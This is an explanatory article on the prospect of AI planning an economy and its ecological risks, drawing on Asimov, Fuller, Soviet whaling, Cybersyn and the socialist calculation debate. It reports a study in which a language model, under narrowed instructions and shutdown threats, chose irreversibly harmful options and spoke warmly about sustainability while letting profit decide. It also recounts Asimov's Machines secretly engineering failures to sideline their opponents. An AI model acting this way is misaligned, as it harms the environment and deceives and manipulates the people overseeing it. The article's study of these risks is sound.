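# AI management of the economy and the risk of ecological damage

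## What it would mean for AI to manage an economy

AI management of an economy means that AI systems set the prices, taxes, quotas or production plans that people in governments and companies set today. No AI system does this for a whole country. The prospect matters for the environment because every economy depends on forests, fisheries, rivers and the climate, yet much of what they supply has no price. A system that searches for the most valuable plan will use up any resource its instructions leave out if doing so raises the plan's total value. It may also be unclear who is accountable for the result, since the official or manager in charge may never have seen a decision that emptied a fishery.

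Isaac Asimov imagined an economy managed by AI in "The Evitable Conflict", a short story published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in June 1950. In the story, set in 2052, four computers called the Machines each run one region of the world economy, and war and famine have ended. Then small errors appear. A steel company makes too much steel, a canal in Mexico falls behind schedule, and a mercury mine in Spain loses output. The head of the world government suspects sabotage by people who ignore the Machines' instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin argues instead that the Machines are causing these mild failures deliberately, to push their opponents out of influential jobs. They must protect humanity, and humanity now depends on them. She adds that disobeying the Machines doesn't help, because they treat each manager's habit of disobeying as data and correct for it in the next instruction.

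Nature appears in the story almost only as a source of supplies. An official in Asia describes replanted forests and converted jungle as part of the yeast industry that feeds his region. His colleague in the tropics is proud of thinned jungles, watered deserts and the extermination of the tsetse fly. Neither mentions any harm. Four questions apply to both the story and real systems: what did the system maximise, what did its instructions leave out or limit, what happened to the resource, and who could have stopped it? The Machines maximised the good of humanity, and their instructions left out every other species. Jungle became feedstock and farmland, and by the end nobody could stop the Machines.

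In *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth*, the American designer Buckminster Fuller (1969) described the planet as a ship whose crew fights over the controls. He was hopeful that computers could get rival politicians and ideologies to agree on a course, writing that "it will be resolved by the computer". He reasoned that airline passengers already trusted computers to land them in fog, and that a politician who could never yield to a rival could yield to a calculation without losing face. Fuller also compared fossil fuels to a car battery, which exists to turn the starter motor. He argued that humanity must not burn them faster than the Earth forms them, and should get the rest of its energy from sun, wind, water and tides.

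That rule came from Fuller, though, and someone would have had to give it to a computer. He called the machines' solutions "utterly impersonal", which is true of the arithmetic but doubtful for the choice of what to count. In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) revive his hope, this time for large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. They qualify it on this point because such models grow out of training instead of following a designer's rational algorithm, and have biases that outsiders struggle to measure.

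### One planner, or many firms with nobody in charge

Asimov and Fuller both pictured central direction of the economy. Such an AI planner sets prices, taxes, quotas or production for many economic actors, and a government would have to install it deliberately. Citizens could then, at least in principle, read and dispute its instructions, and an office would have the power to switch it off. But its mistakes would affect every industry at once.

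An economy of automated firms can arise without anyone deciding to create one. Suppose thousands of companies each hand purchasing, pricing and production to software set to maximize that company's profit. Together, these programs determine how much timber the country cuts and how much water it draws, although nobody has set a figure for either. Firms under human managers already produce this result. It causes problems when firms share a commons, a resource that many can use and that each user's take reduces, because a company that limits its catch in a fishery, for example, leaves more fish for its competitors. Automation could make this worse by removing delays and scruples that sometimes slow people down. A regulator would also have no obvious way to shut the system down, since stopping one firm's program leaves the others running.

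Both arrangements allow different degrees of delegation, which means handing a decision to a system. The system may just give advice, such as proposing a catch limit that a minister then signs or refuses. It may set prices or quotas itself, with officials free to revise the rules afterwards. Or it may place orders and close plants before anyone has reviewed the decision. The boundaries between these degrees are not sharp. A minister who signs every recommendation without reading it has delegated almost as much as one who has given up the power to sign. In Asimov's fiction, the Machines only give advice, and one official insists that his region could do without it, but the Machines still rule.

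As of late 2026, no country has put an AI planner in charge of its economy, though two governments have given AI a formal role and some firms let software run particular operations. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, note that AI agents can already act without human intervention. Northen and Wang say that people increasingly use language models to make, and even carry out, decisions that affect the planet. Both are general claims about a trend and do not measure it.

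Northen and Wang measured how a language model's choices change when its instructions narrow. They gave an open model, Qwen3-30B, 40 operational decisions at each of six levels of pressure. The lowest level used neutral wording. At higher levels, they told the model to treat a single metric as its only objective, threatened it with decommissioning, or told it to ignore side effects. In 22 of the 40 decisions, one option did irreversible harm for a near-term gain, and the model took that option about 25% of the time, averaged over the levels. When they also told the model to talk warmly about sustainability but let the near-term business figure decide, the share rose to about 97%.

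The decisions were hypothetical and the model had to choose within a few words, so these percentages don't carry over to a planner with time to calculate. Both authors also work at Bioaligned Labs, which trains models meant to resist such pressure. In their survey of 21 current models, the best group already scored at the bottom of the scale for harmful choices. Still, changing only the wording raised the figure from 25% to 97%.

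### An economy with two products

A toy economy makes it possible to follow the effect of such instructions exactly. It produces two goods in quantities x and y. A unit of x is worth 5 and a unit of y is worth 2. Each unit takes one unit of labour, and the economy has 100, so x + y can be at most 100. A unit of x releases 3 units of emissions and a unit of y releases 1, so total emissions are 3x + y.

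The planner's *objective*, the quantity it maximises, is the value of output, 5x + 2y. The labour supply is a *constraint*, a limit that no plan may exceed. Any *optimiser* (a human or machine procedure that searches for the plan with the highest objective value) will arrive at x = 100 and y = 0, because both goods need the same labour per unit and x is worth more. Output is then worth 500 and emissions are 300. Emissions appear in neither the objective nor the constraint, so the best plan would be the same if they were zero or three million.

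The value of output is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and it works as long as nothing else they care about gets worse as output rises. Suppose that each unit of emissions does 1.8 of damage to people who neither make nor buy either good. Economists call this an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on others and is missing from the price. The plan now produces output worth 500 but does 540 of harm, so the country would have been better off producing nothing, even though the planner's figures show this as the best year possible.

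A planner can include the damage in its objective, calculate correctly and still recommend causing it, because damage often comes late. Planners usually reduce future gains and losses by a yearly percentage that somebody chooses, called the *discount rate*. If the 540 of harm arrives in fifty years and the rate is 5%, it counts as about 47 today, and the all-x plan appears to produce a net gain of 453. At 1%, the harm counts as about 328 and the plan still shows a gain of 172.

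If a carbon budget caps emissions at 180, the planner has to replace some x with y. Each replacement reduces the value of output by 3 and emissions by 2, so cutting emissions from 300 to 180 takes 60 replacements. The best plan becomes x = 40 and y = 60, and the value of output falls to 320.

The cap has a *shadow price*, which is how much the objective would rise if the constraint were loosened by one unit. With 181 units of emissions allowed, the planner could turn half a unit of y back into x and gain 1.5, so the shadow price is 1.5. The cap also lowers the shadow price of labour, because an extra unit of labour added 5 to output before the cap and adds only 0.5 after it. Room for emissions is now the country's scarcest resource, though no market price reflects this.

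### A charge instead of a cap

Instead of capping emissions, the planner could charge firms the shadow price of 1.5 for each unit and let them decide what to make. In theory, every cap has a charge that supports the same plan. In this economy, however, the charge has to be exact, and even an exact charge doesn't quite reproduce the plan.

| Policy | x | y | Value of output | Emissions | Emissions with smoother technology |
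|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 0 | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Cap of 180 | 40 | 60 | 320 | 180 | 180 |
| Charge of 1.4 | 100 | 0 | 500 | 300 | 188 |
| Charge of 1.6 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 172 |

At a charge of 1.4, a unit of x earns 0.8 after the charge and a unit of y earns 0.6. Every firm keeps making x, and emissions stay at 300, the same as with no charge. At 1.6, x earns 0.2 and y earns 0.4, so every firm switches to y and emissions drop to 100. A price error of less than 7% therefore either puts emissions two-thirds over the cap or loses 120 of output that the cap would have allowed. At exactly 1.5, the two goods earn the same, and emissions could be anywhere from 100 to 300.

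This happens because, with this technology, each unit of emissions cut reduces output by 1.5, whether it is the first unit or the two-hundredth. A charge just under 1.5 therefore leads to no cuts, and a charge just over it leads to all of them. Real industries usually respond more gradually. Suppose that workshops differ, and that a unit of labour making x yields 7 in the best workshop, 5 in the fortieth and 2 in the hundredth, while labour making y yields 2 everywhere. The plan without a limit still emits 300, and the cap still leads to 40 of x and 60 of y with a shadow price of 1.5. But each increase of 0.1 in the charge now cuts emissions by only 8, as the last column of the table shows, so the same pricing error does little harm.

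Martin Weitzman's 1974 rule for choosing between a pollution charge and a cap compares how quickly the cost of each further cut rises with how quickly its benefit changes. If that cost barely rises while damage climbs steeply, a mistaken charge is the greater danger, so a cap is safer. A charge is better when the cost climbs steeply and damage does not, because a cap set slightly too tight can then be very expensive. Paulson-Gjerde and Grossman tested the rule on nonlinear cost and benefit functions in *Implications of nonlinearity in environmental instrument choice* and found Weitzman largely correct.

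A cap is not always better than a tax, even for living resources. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003), in *Prices versus Quantities in Fisheries Models*, conclude that taxes are likely to work better than tradable quotas for schooling fish that boats can find without searching, if the marginal cost curve is steeper than the marginal benefit curve. They warn that the analysis might not hold for fisheries where boats must search.

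To set an ideal charge on pollution, a planner would need to know the damage from each additional unit, and Baumol and Oates (1971) observed that this has rarely been possible. They proposed starting with an admittedly somewhat arbitrary standard, such as requiring the oxygen dissolved in a river to stay above a certain level 99% of the time. The planner then raises charges until polluters meet the standard. They proved that, for a given set of final outputs, such charges achieve the required reduction at the lowest cost.

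An AI planner could look for the right charge by trial and error, raising it when emissions are too high and lowering it when they are too low. With the smoother technology, the search can settle on a charge of 1.5. In the original economy, emissions swing between 300 and 100 without settling at 180, and adjusting the charge faster only makes the swings more frequent. For a pollutant that builds up slowly, the average might be tolerable. But a fish stock that collapses while the charge is too low may not recover when the charge goes up again.

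Growth widens the difference between a charge and a cap. Suppose that automation doubles the labour available to 200 units. Without any limit, emissions double to 600. Under the same charge of 1.6 that had held them at 100, they rise to 200, above the old limit. The cap keeps them at 180, and its shadow price rises from 1.5 to 2. O'Neill and colleagues favour caps on resources for a related reason, the *rebound effect*, in which using a resource more efficiently leads to extra use of it. They expect explosive growth driven by AI to outweigh any savings per unit. That growth may never come, but the case for a cap is strongest if AI does what its developers hope.

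### Nine limits at once

A real planner would face many environmental pressures besides emissions. The most widely used list is the *planetary boundaries*, nine estimated limits on human pressure on the Earth system, which a group of 29 scientists introduced in 2009. Global Agriculture's *Planetary Health Check*, an article on an earlier assessment, lists them as covering climate change, biosphere integrity, land use, fresh water, biogeochemical flows (chiefly nitrogen and phosphorus), novel entities such as synthetic chemicals, ocean acidification, aerosols in the air, and the ozone layer. That assessment counted six boundaries breached, while *Planetary Health Check 2025* (Sakschewski and Rockström, 2025) counted seven, all with pressure still rising. Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026*, a companion page made with the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, also gives seven.

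A planner couldn't simply adopt the nine planetary boundaries as caps. They are estimates, and risk rises gradually beyond each one, so science alone can't determine how much risk to accept. Each boundary is itself a proxy, because it uses one or two measured variables to represent a whole process.

A planner also can't safely deal with them one at a time. Suppose that a unit of y needs 4 units of river water and a unit of x needs only 1. When the emissions cap moves the country from 100 units of x to 40 of x and 60 of y, water use rises from 100 to 280, but neither the planner's objective nor its constraints include water use. AI researchers have proved a general theorem about objectives that omit something people value. In this example, a second cap, of 200 on water, would repair the omission and reduce output by only about 7, but somebody has to know about the river and add the cap.

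## Whaling under profit maximisation and under Soviet output plans

A planner can also destroy a living resource that it has counted correctly. The Canadian mathematician Colin Clark studied a hunter who owns an entire animal population, has no competitors and knows exactly how fast the animals breed. *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (Clark, 1973) showed that this owner may earn the most by killing all of them, even though he, unlike a firm that shares a commons, would receive the whole gain from hunting less. *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised* (Swanson, 1994) credits Clark with the framework for most later work on the subject.

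### Why a sole owner may kill the last whale

Suppose x whales live in an ocean with room for K. Each year, births exceed natural deaths by rx(1 − x/K), where r is the growth rate of a small population with plenty of food. This surplus is largest when x is half of K and falls to zero when x reaches K. An owner who catches the surplus each year keeps the stock constant.

Assume also that hunting costs nothing and that every whale sells for the same price. The owner can kill one more whale today and invest the money, which earns the discount rate d. Or the owner can leave that whale in the sea, where it raises the yearly surplus by r(1 − 2x/K), the slope of the growth curve. Killing more whales pays as long as d is the higher of the two. The owner therefore stops where

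r(1 − 2x/K) = d, which gives a best stock of x = (K/2)(1 − d/r).

With illustrative values of r = 5% and K = 150,000, the most profitable stock is 45,000 whales at a discount rate of 2%, and zero at 5% or more. A stock of 75,000 whales produces the largest possible surplus, 1,875 a year. If the owner instead sells all 75,000 and invests the money at 5%, the interest each year equals the price of 3,750 whales, twice the income from the sustainable catch. The price of a whale makes no difference, because a higher price raises both incomes in the same proportion. The owner would have a reason to wait only if they expected the price to keep rising.

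But hunting costs money, and whales become harder to find as they grow scarce. Suppose the cost of catching a whale doubles whenever the population halves, and exceeds the sale price below 30,000 whales. The owner then has no reason to kill the last whale, or even to reduce the population to 30,000, because each whale left in the sea also makes the others cheaper to catch.

| Discount rate | Best stock, free hunting | Yearly catch, free hunting | Best stock, rising hunting costs |
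|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75,000 | 1,875 | 90,000 |
| 2% | 45,000 | 1,575 | 72,000 |
| 4% | 15,000 | 675 | 60,000 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 56,000 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 43,000 |

Different assumptions about hunting can reverse the result. In *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, Sinn (1982) changed only the harvest technology in a related model where extinction was optimal for slow-growing species, and found that even a species with very low growth potential should survive. Sinn notes that Clark himself had stressed that extinction is optimal only if further conditions hold.

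Rising costs don't protect every species, however. In *Open Access and Extinction*, Berck (1979) reduced the conditions for extinction to whether hunting is still profitable when too few animals remain to sustain the population. Better ships and sonar make extinction more likely. So does a common species whose catch covers the cost of the voyage, since the crew can then kill any rare whales it meets.

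Whether extinction is optimal can also depend on how many animals past hunting has left. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, by Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, dropped the assumption that benefits rise in proportion to the catch. Without that assumption, a discount rate above the species' growth potential makes extinction optimal only if the initial stock is small. Cropper's *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* found that if a species has a minimum viable population and few enough animals remain, a sole owner can profit most by killing them all, at any discount rate.

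An owner who does this has made no financial mistake. Anyone who objects would have to challenge the discount rate, which is also central to disputes over climate policy, or the idea of treating whales as an investment at all.

### Targets, bonuses and gross weight

Soviet whalers devastated whale populations even though their industry had no owner seeking to maximise profit. The Soviet Union signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946, but from 1948 its fleets secretly broke the rules for about three decades. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) describes how the industry worked, drawing on formerly secret reports and interviews with whalers and biologists. Gosplan, the state planning committee, set five-year, annual and monthly production targets. Workers who met their target received a 25% salary bonus, which rose to 60% if they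 beat the target by 20%.

Planners often used one year's output as the next year's target. A fleet that beat its target by 20% five years running would have caught two and a half times the original target in the fifth year. Real growth was slower. Ivashchenko and colleagues found only one fleet that had beaten a yearly target by that much, though they had reports from only some of the fleets. In the 1961–62 season, the fleet of the factory ship *Sovetskaya Rossiya* produced about 141,900 tons against a target of 128,500. Its target for the next season was 138,150 tons, and it produced about 154,000. A catch that keeps rising eventually exceeds any whale population's surplus, and the stock then shrinks.

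The main target was the raw weight of whales caught, which crews estimated from each animal's length. The ministry in charge evaluated whaling by the same system as fishing, where nearly the whole fish becomes a product, but whalers discarded much or most of each whale. When catcher boats killed whales faster than the factory ship could process them, carcasses rotted. The crew then stripped off the blubber and threw away the rest, or measured the whale and pushed it overboard intact, and the whale still counted towards gross output.

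The products *Sovetskaya Rossiya* listed for 1961–62, including blubber, frozen meat, bone meal and liver, weighed about 27% as much as its gross output. Bone meal is dry, so the crew used somewhat more of each whale than this suggests.

This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The usual version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Gross weight is a reasonable proxy for useful output in a fishery, but once whalers earned bonuses for it, they had a reason to produce weight that was of no use to anyone.

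A better measure of output would not have saved the whales, because the target did not include the number of whales left in the sea. If the plan had rewarded only oil and meat, crews would have wasted fewer carcasses but still needed to produce more every year. More computing power, which Soviet planners also wanted, would only have helped them reach the same tonnage with fewer ships.

A profit target might not have prevented the collapse either. *On Improving Industrial Management* (Kosygin, 1965), the Soviet premier's reform decree, called for judging enterprises less by gross output and more by profitability, sales and quality, but whaling inspectors were still reporting on gross-output targets in 1968. *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014) concludes from internal reports that the large new fleets were apparently profitable until the end of the 1960s, though it cautions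 that Soviet prices make "profit" hard to interpret. A profit target would have discouraged killing whales that nobody could use, but those fleets could make money while the whale populations collapsed.

### The people who could have stopped it

Biologists sailed with nearly every fleet, but planners routinely ignored their warnings. In 1967, the biologists reported that the Gulf of Alaska, the Bering Sea and the waters around the Aleutian Islands had lost all value for whaling. Dmitriy Tormosov, who worked as both a biologist and an inspector, explained why the ships carried scientists: "Everyone else had science, so we should too." He also secretly kept more than 57,000 catch records that the rules required him to destroy, and much of the true history comes from them.

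Each fleet was supposed to carry a government inspector to enforce the international rules. The inspector worked for the same ministry as the whalers and received the same bonuses. After missing its August target in 1967, the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet went to the coast of Sakhalin in September and killed 126 right whales, a protected species. It beat its September gross-output target by 69%. In their report for the season, the inspectors described their main task as helping to fulfil the plan and reducing violations, and acknowledged that the fleet could not have met its yearly target within the rules.

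The ministry gave contradictory orders. In 1968, according to a report that Ivashchenko and Clapham quote, the same fleet received two coded telegrams at once. A deputy fisheries minister objected to the killing of undersized sperm whales, while two other officials suggested adding 12,000 tons to the plan. The inspectors issued their strictest warnings, and the fleet caught nothing for three days. The ministry then sent further instructions, after which the inspectors and the fleet's managers agreed to do whatever the plan required.

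### What the false figures did to the rules

Soviet fleets killed about 532,500 whales in the Antarctic and the North Pacific but reported about 355,400. The table gives totals for each ocean and some of the largest discrepancies that Ivashchenko and Clapham list.

| Whales | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic, all species, 1946–86 | 185,768 | 338,336 |
| Antarctic humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
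| Antarctic blue, including pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Antarctic fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| North Pacific, all species, 1948–79 | 169,615 | 194,177 |
| North Pacific right | 11 | 681 |

Fleets reported more Antarctic fin whales than they killed, probably in part because officials recorded protected whales as legal species. In the two Antarctic seasons from 1959 to 1961, two fleets took about 25,000 humpbacks, leaving so few that shore stations in Australia and New Zealand closed. The eastern North Pacific has 30 right whales by a recent estimate, though nineteenth-century hunters had already greatly reduced that population.

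The false figures also misled the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which set the rules under the convention. Soviet crews in the North Pacific were killing many undersized female sperm whales and reporting them as males. The IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males, and lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to take smaller females instead. This directed the hunt towards the animals that the Soviet fleets had already depleted. Three scientists appointed by the IWC to assess Antarctic stocks noticed that the Soviet data made no sense and left most of it out of their analysis.

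Honest catch reports alone would not have protected the whales, because the IWC often set limits above what its own scientists recommended. It also counted whales in "blue whale units", each equal to one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. A country could fill its share with any mixture, so the cap did nothing to protect the species in most danger. Because the unit compared whales by oil yield, the cap was also a poor proxy for the state of whale populations. The IWC replaced it with separate limits for each species only in 1971 and 1972. Many fisheries now have a catch limit for each stock.

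Norway proposed international observers in the mid-1950s, and the scheme began in 1972. The observers on Soviet ships came from Japan, which was buying Soviet whale meat at the time. Soviet fleets still illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year, according to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*. Crews needed to distract an observer for only about half an hour while they cut up a whale. Other governments had long suspected cheating, but the convention had no procedure for one country to report another's violations. Norway also feared that an accusation would drive the Soviet Union out of the convention.

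### A theorem about what an objective leaves out

The damage didn't depend on the peculiarities of Soviet planning. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about objectives that include only some of what people care about. In its model, a person values several features of the world, such as oil, meat and whales in the sea, and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. A "robot", the paper's word for any AI system, maximises an objective that rises with some of these features and ignores the rest.

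If the process converges, every feature that the objective omits ends at its lowest possible level. Suppose that some whales remained after it converged. Removing a few would free resources that the robot could use to make more oil, which would raise the value of its objective, so the process could not have converged. The same argument applies to every other omitted feature.

At first, the gains from this are often worth more than the losses. Suppose that people value oil and living whales equally, and that physical limits keep the sum of the squares of the two quantities at or below 100. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a limit of this form in an example about online recommendations.) An untouched ocean has 10 units of whales and no oil, for a total value of 10. With 6 units of oil and 8 of whales, the total is 14, and it peaks at about 14.1 when the two quantities are equal. A robot that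 counts only oil continues past this peak, its score still rising, until it has 10 units of oil and no whales, and the total value is back at 10.

The loss stops there because the number of whales cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when the loss has no such floor. For any level of welfare, however low, optimising any partial objective will eventually push people down to that level or below it if two conditions hold. Some omitted feature must be able to fall far enough, and the set of worlds that are both physically possible and at least that good must be compact. Loosely, compact means here that going too far in any direction leads to a world that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Diminishing returns can have this effect, because as oil accumulates, each extra barrel adds less value compared with what it uses up.

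Some of the remedies they prove effective resemble environmental policy. If the robot must leave unchanged every feature its objective omits, any gain in that objective is a real gain. This would cap every kind of damage at once, but somebody would have to know everything that needs protecting.

Another remedy is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals, or switch the robot off. If the robot might do anything between revisions, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. But if it never sacrifices an omitted feature without benefiting its objective, the person can include in each round the features that add the most value per unit of resources. Welfare is then certain to rise as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough between rounds and those features still matter more than the omitted ones. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*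 (2026) lists the paper among works on limiting the power of optimisation for similar reasons.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome under stronger assumptions. In each round, the objective covers only the features that matter most and least at the margin, and the robot must leave everything else unchanged.

### Where real economies differ

No real planner optimises completely. Bad weather, full storage tanks and occasional objections from the ministry slowed the Soviet fleets. Many species survive because killing them would free no resources that anyone wants. In the model, however, the robot always gains by reducing what its objective omits.

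Some features omitted from an objective are even necessary for achieving it. Whale oil requires whales, so a planner that cared about oil production over the next century would have a reason to keep some alive. Clark's result shows how easily a high discount rate can remove that reason, and a monthly bonus gives little reason to conserve whales at all.

In other respects, the model is too optimistic. It assumes that the objective consists of things people want, but the Soviet plan rewarded tonnage, which was only a means of obtaining oil and meat. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple invented case in which this kind of mistake does great harm. An agent can earn a large reward by reaching its real goal, but must then wait a long time to earn more. If the objective gives even a twentieth of that reward for remaining at a step along the way, the agent earns the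 most by staying there and never reaching the goal. The example was built to make this point, so it does not show how often such mistakes cause serious harm.

The model also has one person with one set of preferences, whereas a government has to weigh whalers' jobs against other people's wish to keep whales alive. In the model, any feature can recover once a new objective includes it, but a population of 30 right whales may not. Revising the objective also works only if the person can see the actual state of the world. The IWC revised its rules for sperm whales, but it relied on false figures and made it easier to hunt females.

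## Chile's Cybersyn and whether a computer can plan an economy

The International Whaling Commission could not set sensible rules because it lacked accurate, current data on the catch. Chile's government had a similar problem with its factories in 1971 and tried to solve it with a computer. Salvador Allende, a socialist elected president the year before, had nationalized all the major mining firms and 68 other companies, but economic statistics took about six months to collect.

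Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, CORFO, wrote to the British consultant Stafford Beer for help. Beer applied cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, to managing companies. Together they started Project Cybersyn. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) reconstructs the project's history.

### From the factory to the operations room

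Engineers first visited each factory, drew a flow chart of its production and chose about five figures to track, such as raw materials, energy use or output. The share of workers absent on a given day served as a measure of "social unease".

The factory then sent its figures to Santiago once a day by telex, a machine that transmits typed messages. Medina writes in *Project Cybersyn*, adapted from her 2011 book, that the team had found 400 unused telex machines in storage. The project could use only one mainframe computer.

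A program called Cyberstride checked whether each figure fell within an acceptable range. It also used Bayesian statistics, which revise a probability as evidence arrives, to judge whether a change was a passing anomaly or the start of a trend. Suppose one bad day in ten marks a lasting fall in output, and each further bad day is 90% likely if the fall is lasting but only 10% likely otherwise. The probability of a lasting fall is then 10% after one bad day, 50% after two and 90% after three. A program that waits for the third bad day raises fewer false alarms than one that reacts to the first, but it detects a lasting fall two days later.

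The system was designed to send a warning first to the factory's manager, who had a set time to fix the problem. If he failed, the warning would go to a committee for his industry, then to CORFO's general managers. They could take a hard case to the operations room, which had seven chairs facing each other in a circle surrounded by screens. CORFO's senior management would make the final decision. Beer called setting these deadlines "designing freedom", because a longer deadline gave the factory more independence. A fourth component, an economic simulator called CHECO, was meant to let officials test policies before adopting them.

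In practice, Cybersyn differed from its design. One of the chief programmers told Medina that his office sent its results to CORFO without notifying the factory managers. Shalizi (2022), in notes also titled *Project Cybersyn*, reports that graphic designers drew the slides shown on the screens by hand. CHECO never got past the experimental stage. By May 1973 the team had connected more than 100 enterprises, about 27% of the nationalised sector, but warnings came too late to be much use. In one case, described by Evgeny Morozov in *The New Yorker* in 2014, a cement-factory manager saw a coal shortage coming, went to the mine and dealt with it himself, days before Cybersyn's warning arrived. Managers therefore had little reason to keep sending it figures.

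### The strike of October 1972

The telex network gained an unplanned use in October 1972, when truck owners began a national strike meant to halt the economy. The government used the network to find out which roads were open and where fuel and materials were needed, sending about 2,000 messages a day. According to one official, the network made it possible to coordinate 200 loyal trucks to counter the strike by 40,000 drivers.

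Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive. Shalizi agrees that it gave the government time, but points out that the coordination apparently did not use Cyberstride or the operations room, and that telegrams would have worked just as well. The strike ended after Allende brought senior officers into his cabinet. Ten months later the armed forces overthrew him, and Cybersyn ended too.

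### What Cybersyn counted

Shalizi compares Cybersyn to what companies now call a dashboard. It had no objective and did not search for the best plan, so it was not an AI planner. People decided how to respond to each warning, and they worked for a government that wanted more output and called the effort the "battle of production".

None of the indicators that Medina names measured pollution or the state of a forest or fishery. Energy and raw materials counted only as inputs. The loss of a forest would have triggered a warning only once the sawmill it supplied ran short of logs. The surviving accounts don't connect the project to any particular ecological damage, and it hardly had time to cause any.

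Managers could easily have stopped Cybersyn by ignoring its warnings or sending no data. Beer worried more that people would keep the tools but drop the safeguards, and that the tools then "could become instruments of oppression". The repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa both invited him to build something similar.

The Soviet Union had considered a far larger system. In 1962, the mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed OGAS, a network with a computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 terminals. He estimated that if planning continued on paper, its bureaucracy would grow almost fortyfold by 1980. He also hoped that electronic payments would eventually replace money. He estimated that the network would cost at least 100 billion roubles. The leadership refused to fund it in 1970. The finance minister opposed it because he saw it as a threat to his ministry,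 and some liberals resented it as too much central control. The Communist Party's 1971 congress approved only separate local systems, so the Soviet Union never tested whether such a network could plan an economy.

### Mises, Hayek and Lange

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that no socialist government could calculate rationally. He gave the example of choosing a route for a railway. One route might need a tunnel through a mountain, which takes more cement and labour, while another goes around it and takes more steel and, every year afterwards, more fuel. Engineers can list these quantities, but they can't add tonnes of steel to hours of work. A private company compares the routes by their cost in money. A state that owns every steel mill never buys steel from anyone, so Mises argued that steel would have no real price and the state couldn't tell which route was cheaper.

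In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that planners could announce prices themselves. The planners would raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything left over until supply matched demand. A planner might use the same trial and error to look for the right charge on emissions.

Friedrich Hayek's answer, "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), moved the argument from calculation to information. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of users economise without knowing about the mine. The facts behind that price are scattered among people who each know a little, such as a shipper who knows which steamers are about to sail half empty. Much of this knowledge is also *tacit*, meaning that people use it but can't write it down, so they can't report it to a planner.

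In "The Computer and the Market", published in 1967 after his death, Lange argued that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second and that the market was itself a pre-electronic computing device. He thought some problems were too large for computers, but he expected them to do better than markets at long-term investment, because today's prices are a poor guide to conditions in twenty years, whereas a program can calculate shadow prices for those future conditions.

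### What more computing solves

Lange was right about the size of the equations. Suppose that a tonne of steel takes half a megawatt-hour of electricity, and that power stations use up a tenth of a tonne of steel per megawatt-hour. To deliver 95 tonnes to builders, the mills must make 100, because generating the 50 megawatt-hours they need uses up the other 5. The economist Alec Nove put the number of distinct products in the Soviet economy at about 12 million. If each needs 100 others, the planner has 1.2 billion such input requirements. A good desktop computer can balance them all in minutes by starting from the goods people want, adding their inputs, then the inputs to those inputs, and so on. Finding the best plan instead of just a consistent one is harder, but faster computers help with that.

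Each of those 1.2 billion figures still has to be collected. A manager whose target depends on what his factory can produce has a reason to understate it, and a faster computer doesn't correct his figure, so the plan based on it will still be wrong. Shalizi notes that honest reporting would have become a problem for Cybersyn too if the system had ever mattered enough for managers to cheat. Sensors and satellites could replace some reports, but they may be better at measuring a forest than at measuring how much a workshop could produce.

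Computing also does not reveal what people want when they have had no occasion to choose. New products are even harder to plan for, because a product that nobody has invented is not in the planner's data, and its inventor may learn what it costs only by making it.

### The case that AI changes the answer

AI might be able to collect some of the knowledge that Hayek thought no planner could. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI strengthens the case for making decisions centrally, because it can put tacit local knowledge into a form that others can use and can process far more data.

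Their argument is based on ownership. If only the foreman knows how a furnace behaves, the firm does best to let him decide, because his knowledge can't be separated from him. Once a model has learned it from his instruments and notes, headquarters can own the knowledge and make the decision. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and local managers with less freedom, and find the early evidence largely consistent with this. They also warn that economic centralisation can lead to political centralisation. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of the paper, Goldfarb accepts that they are right to highlight this possibility.

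This makes central control more feasible, but it does not yet show that a government could plan a country's economy. Large firms still buy and sell at market prices, which they use to work out what their plans cost. Hitzig listed an affiliation with OpenAI, which sells the technology, when she and Brynjolfsson presented the work in September 2025.

Martin Sandbu went further in a 2026 *Financial Times* column, suggesting that AI could go beyond prices by predicting who wants, needs or can produce what, and at what cost. Craig Pirrong, a finance professor, wrote a scathing blog post in reply, *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem and Usher in a Centrally Planned Utopia*. He argues that a model may predict which car he would buy, but not how he weighs leisure against income, which might change daily. Production also changes as machines break and workers find better ways to use them,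 while a model learns from past data. Firms already struggle to get their own employees to reveal what they know, and Pirrong sees no reason why it would be easy for AI.

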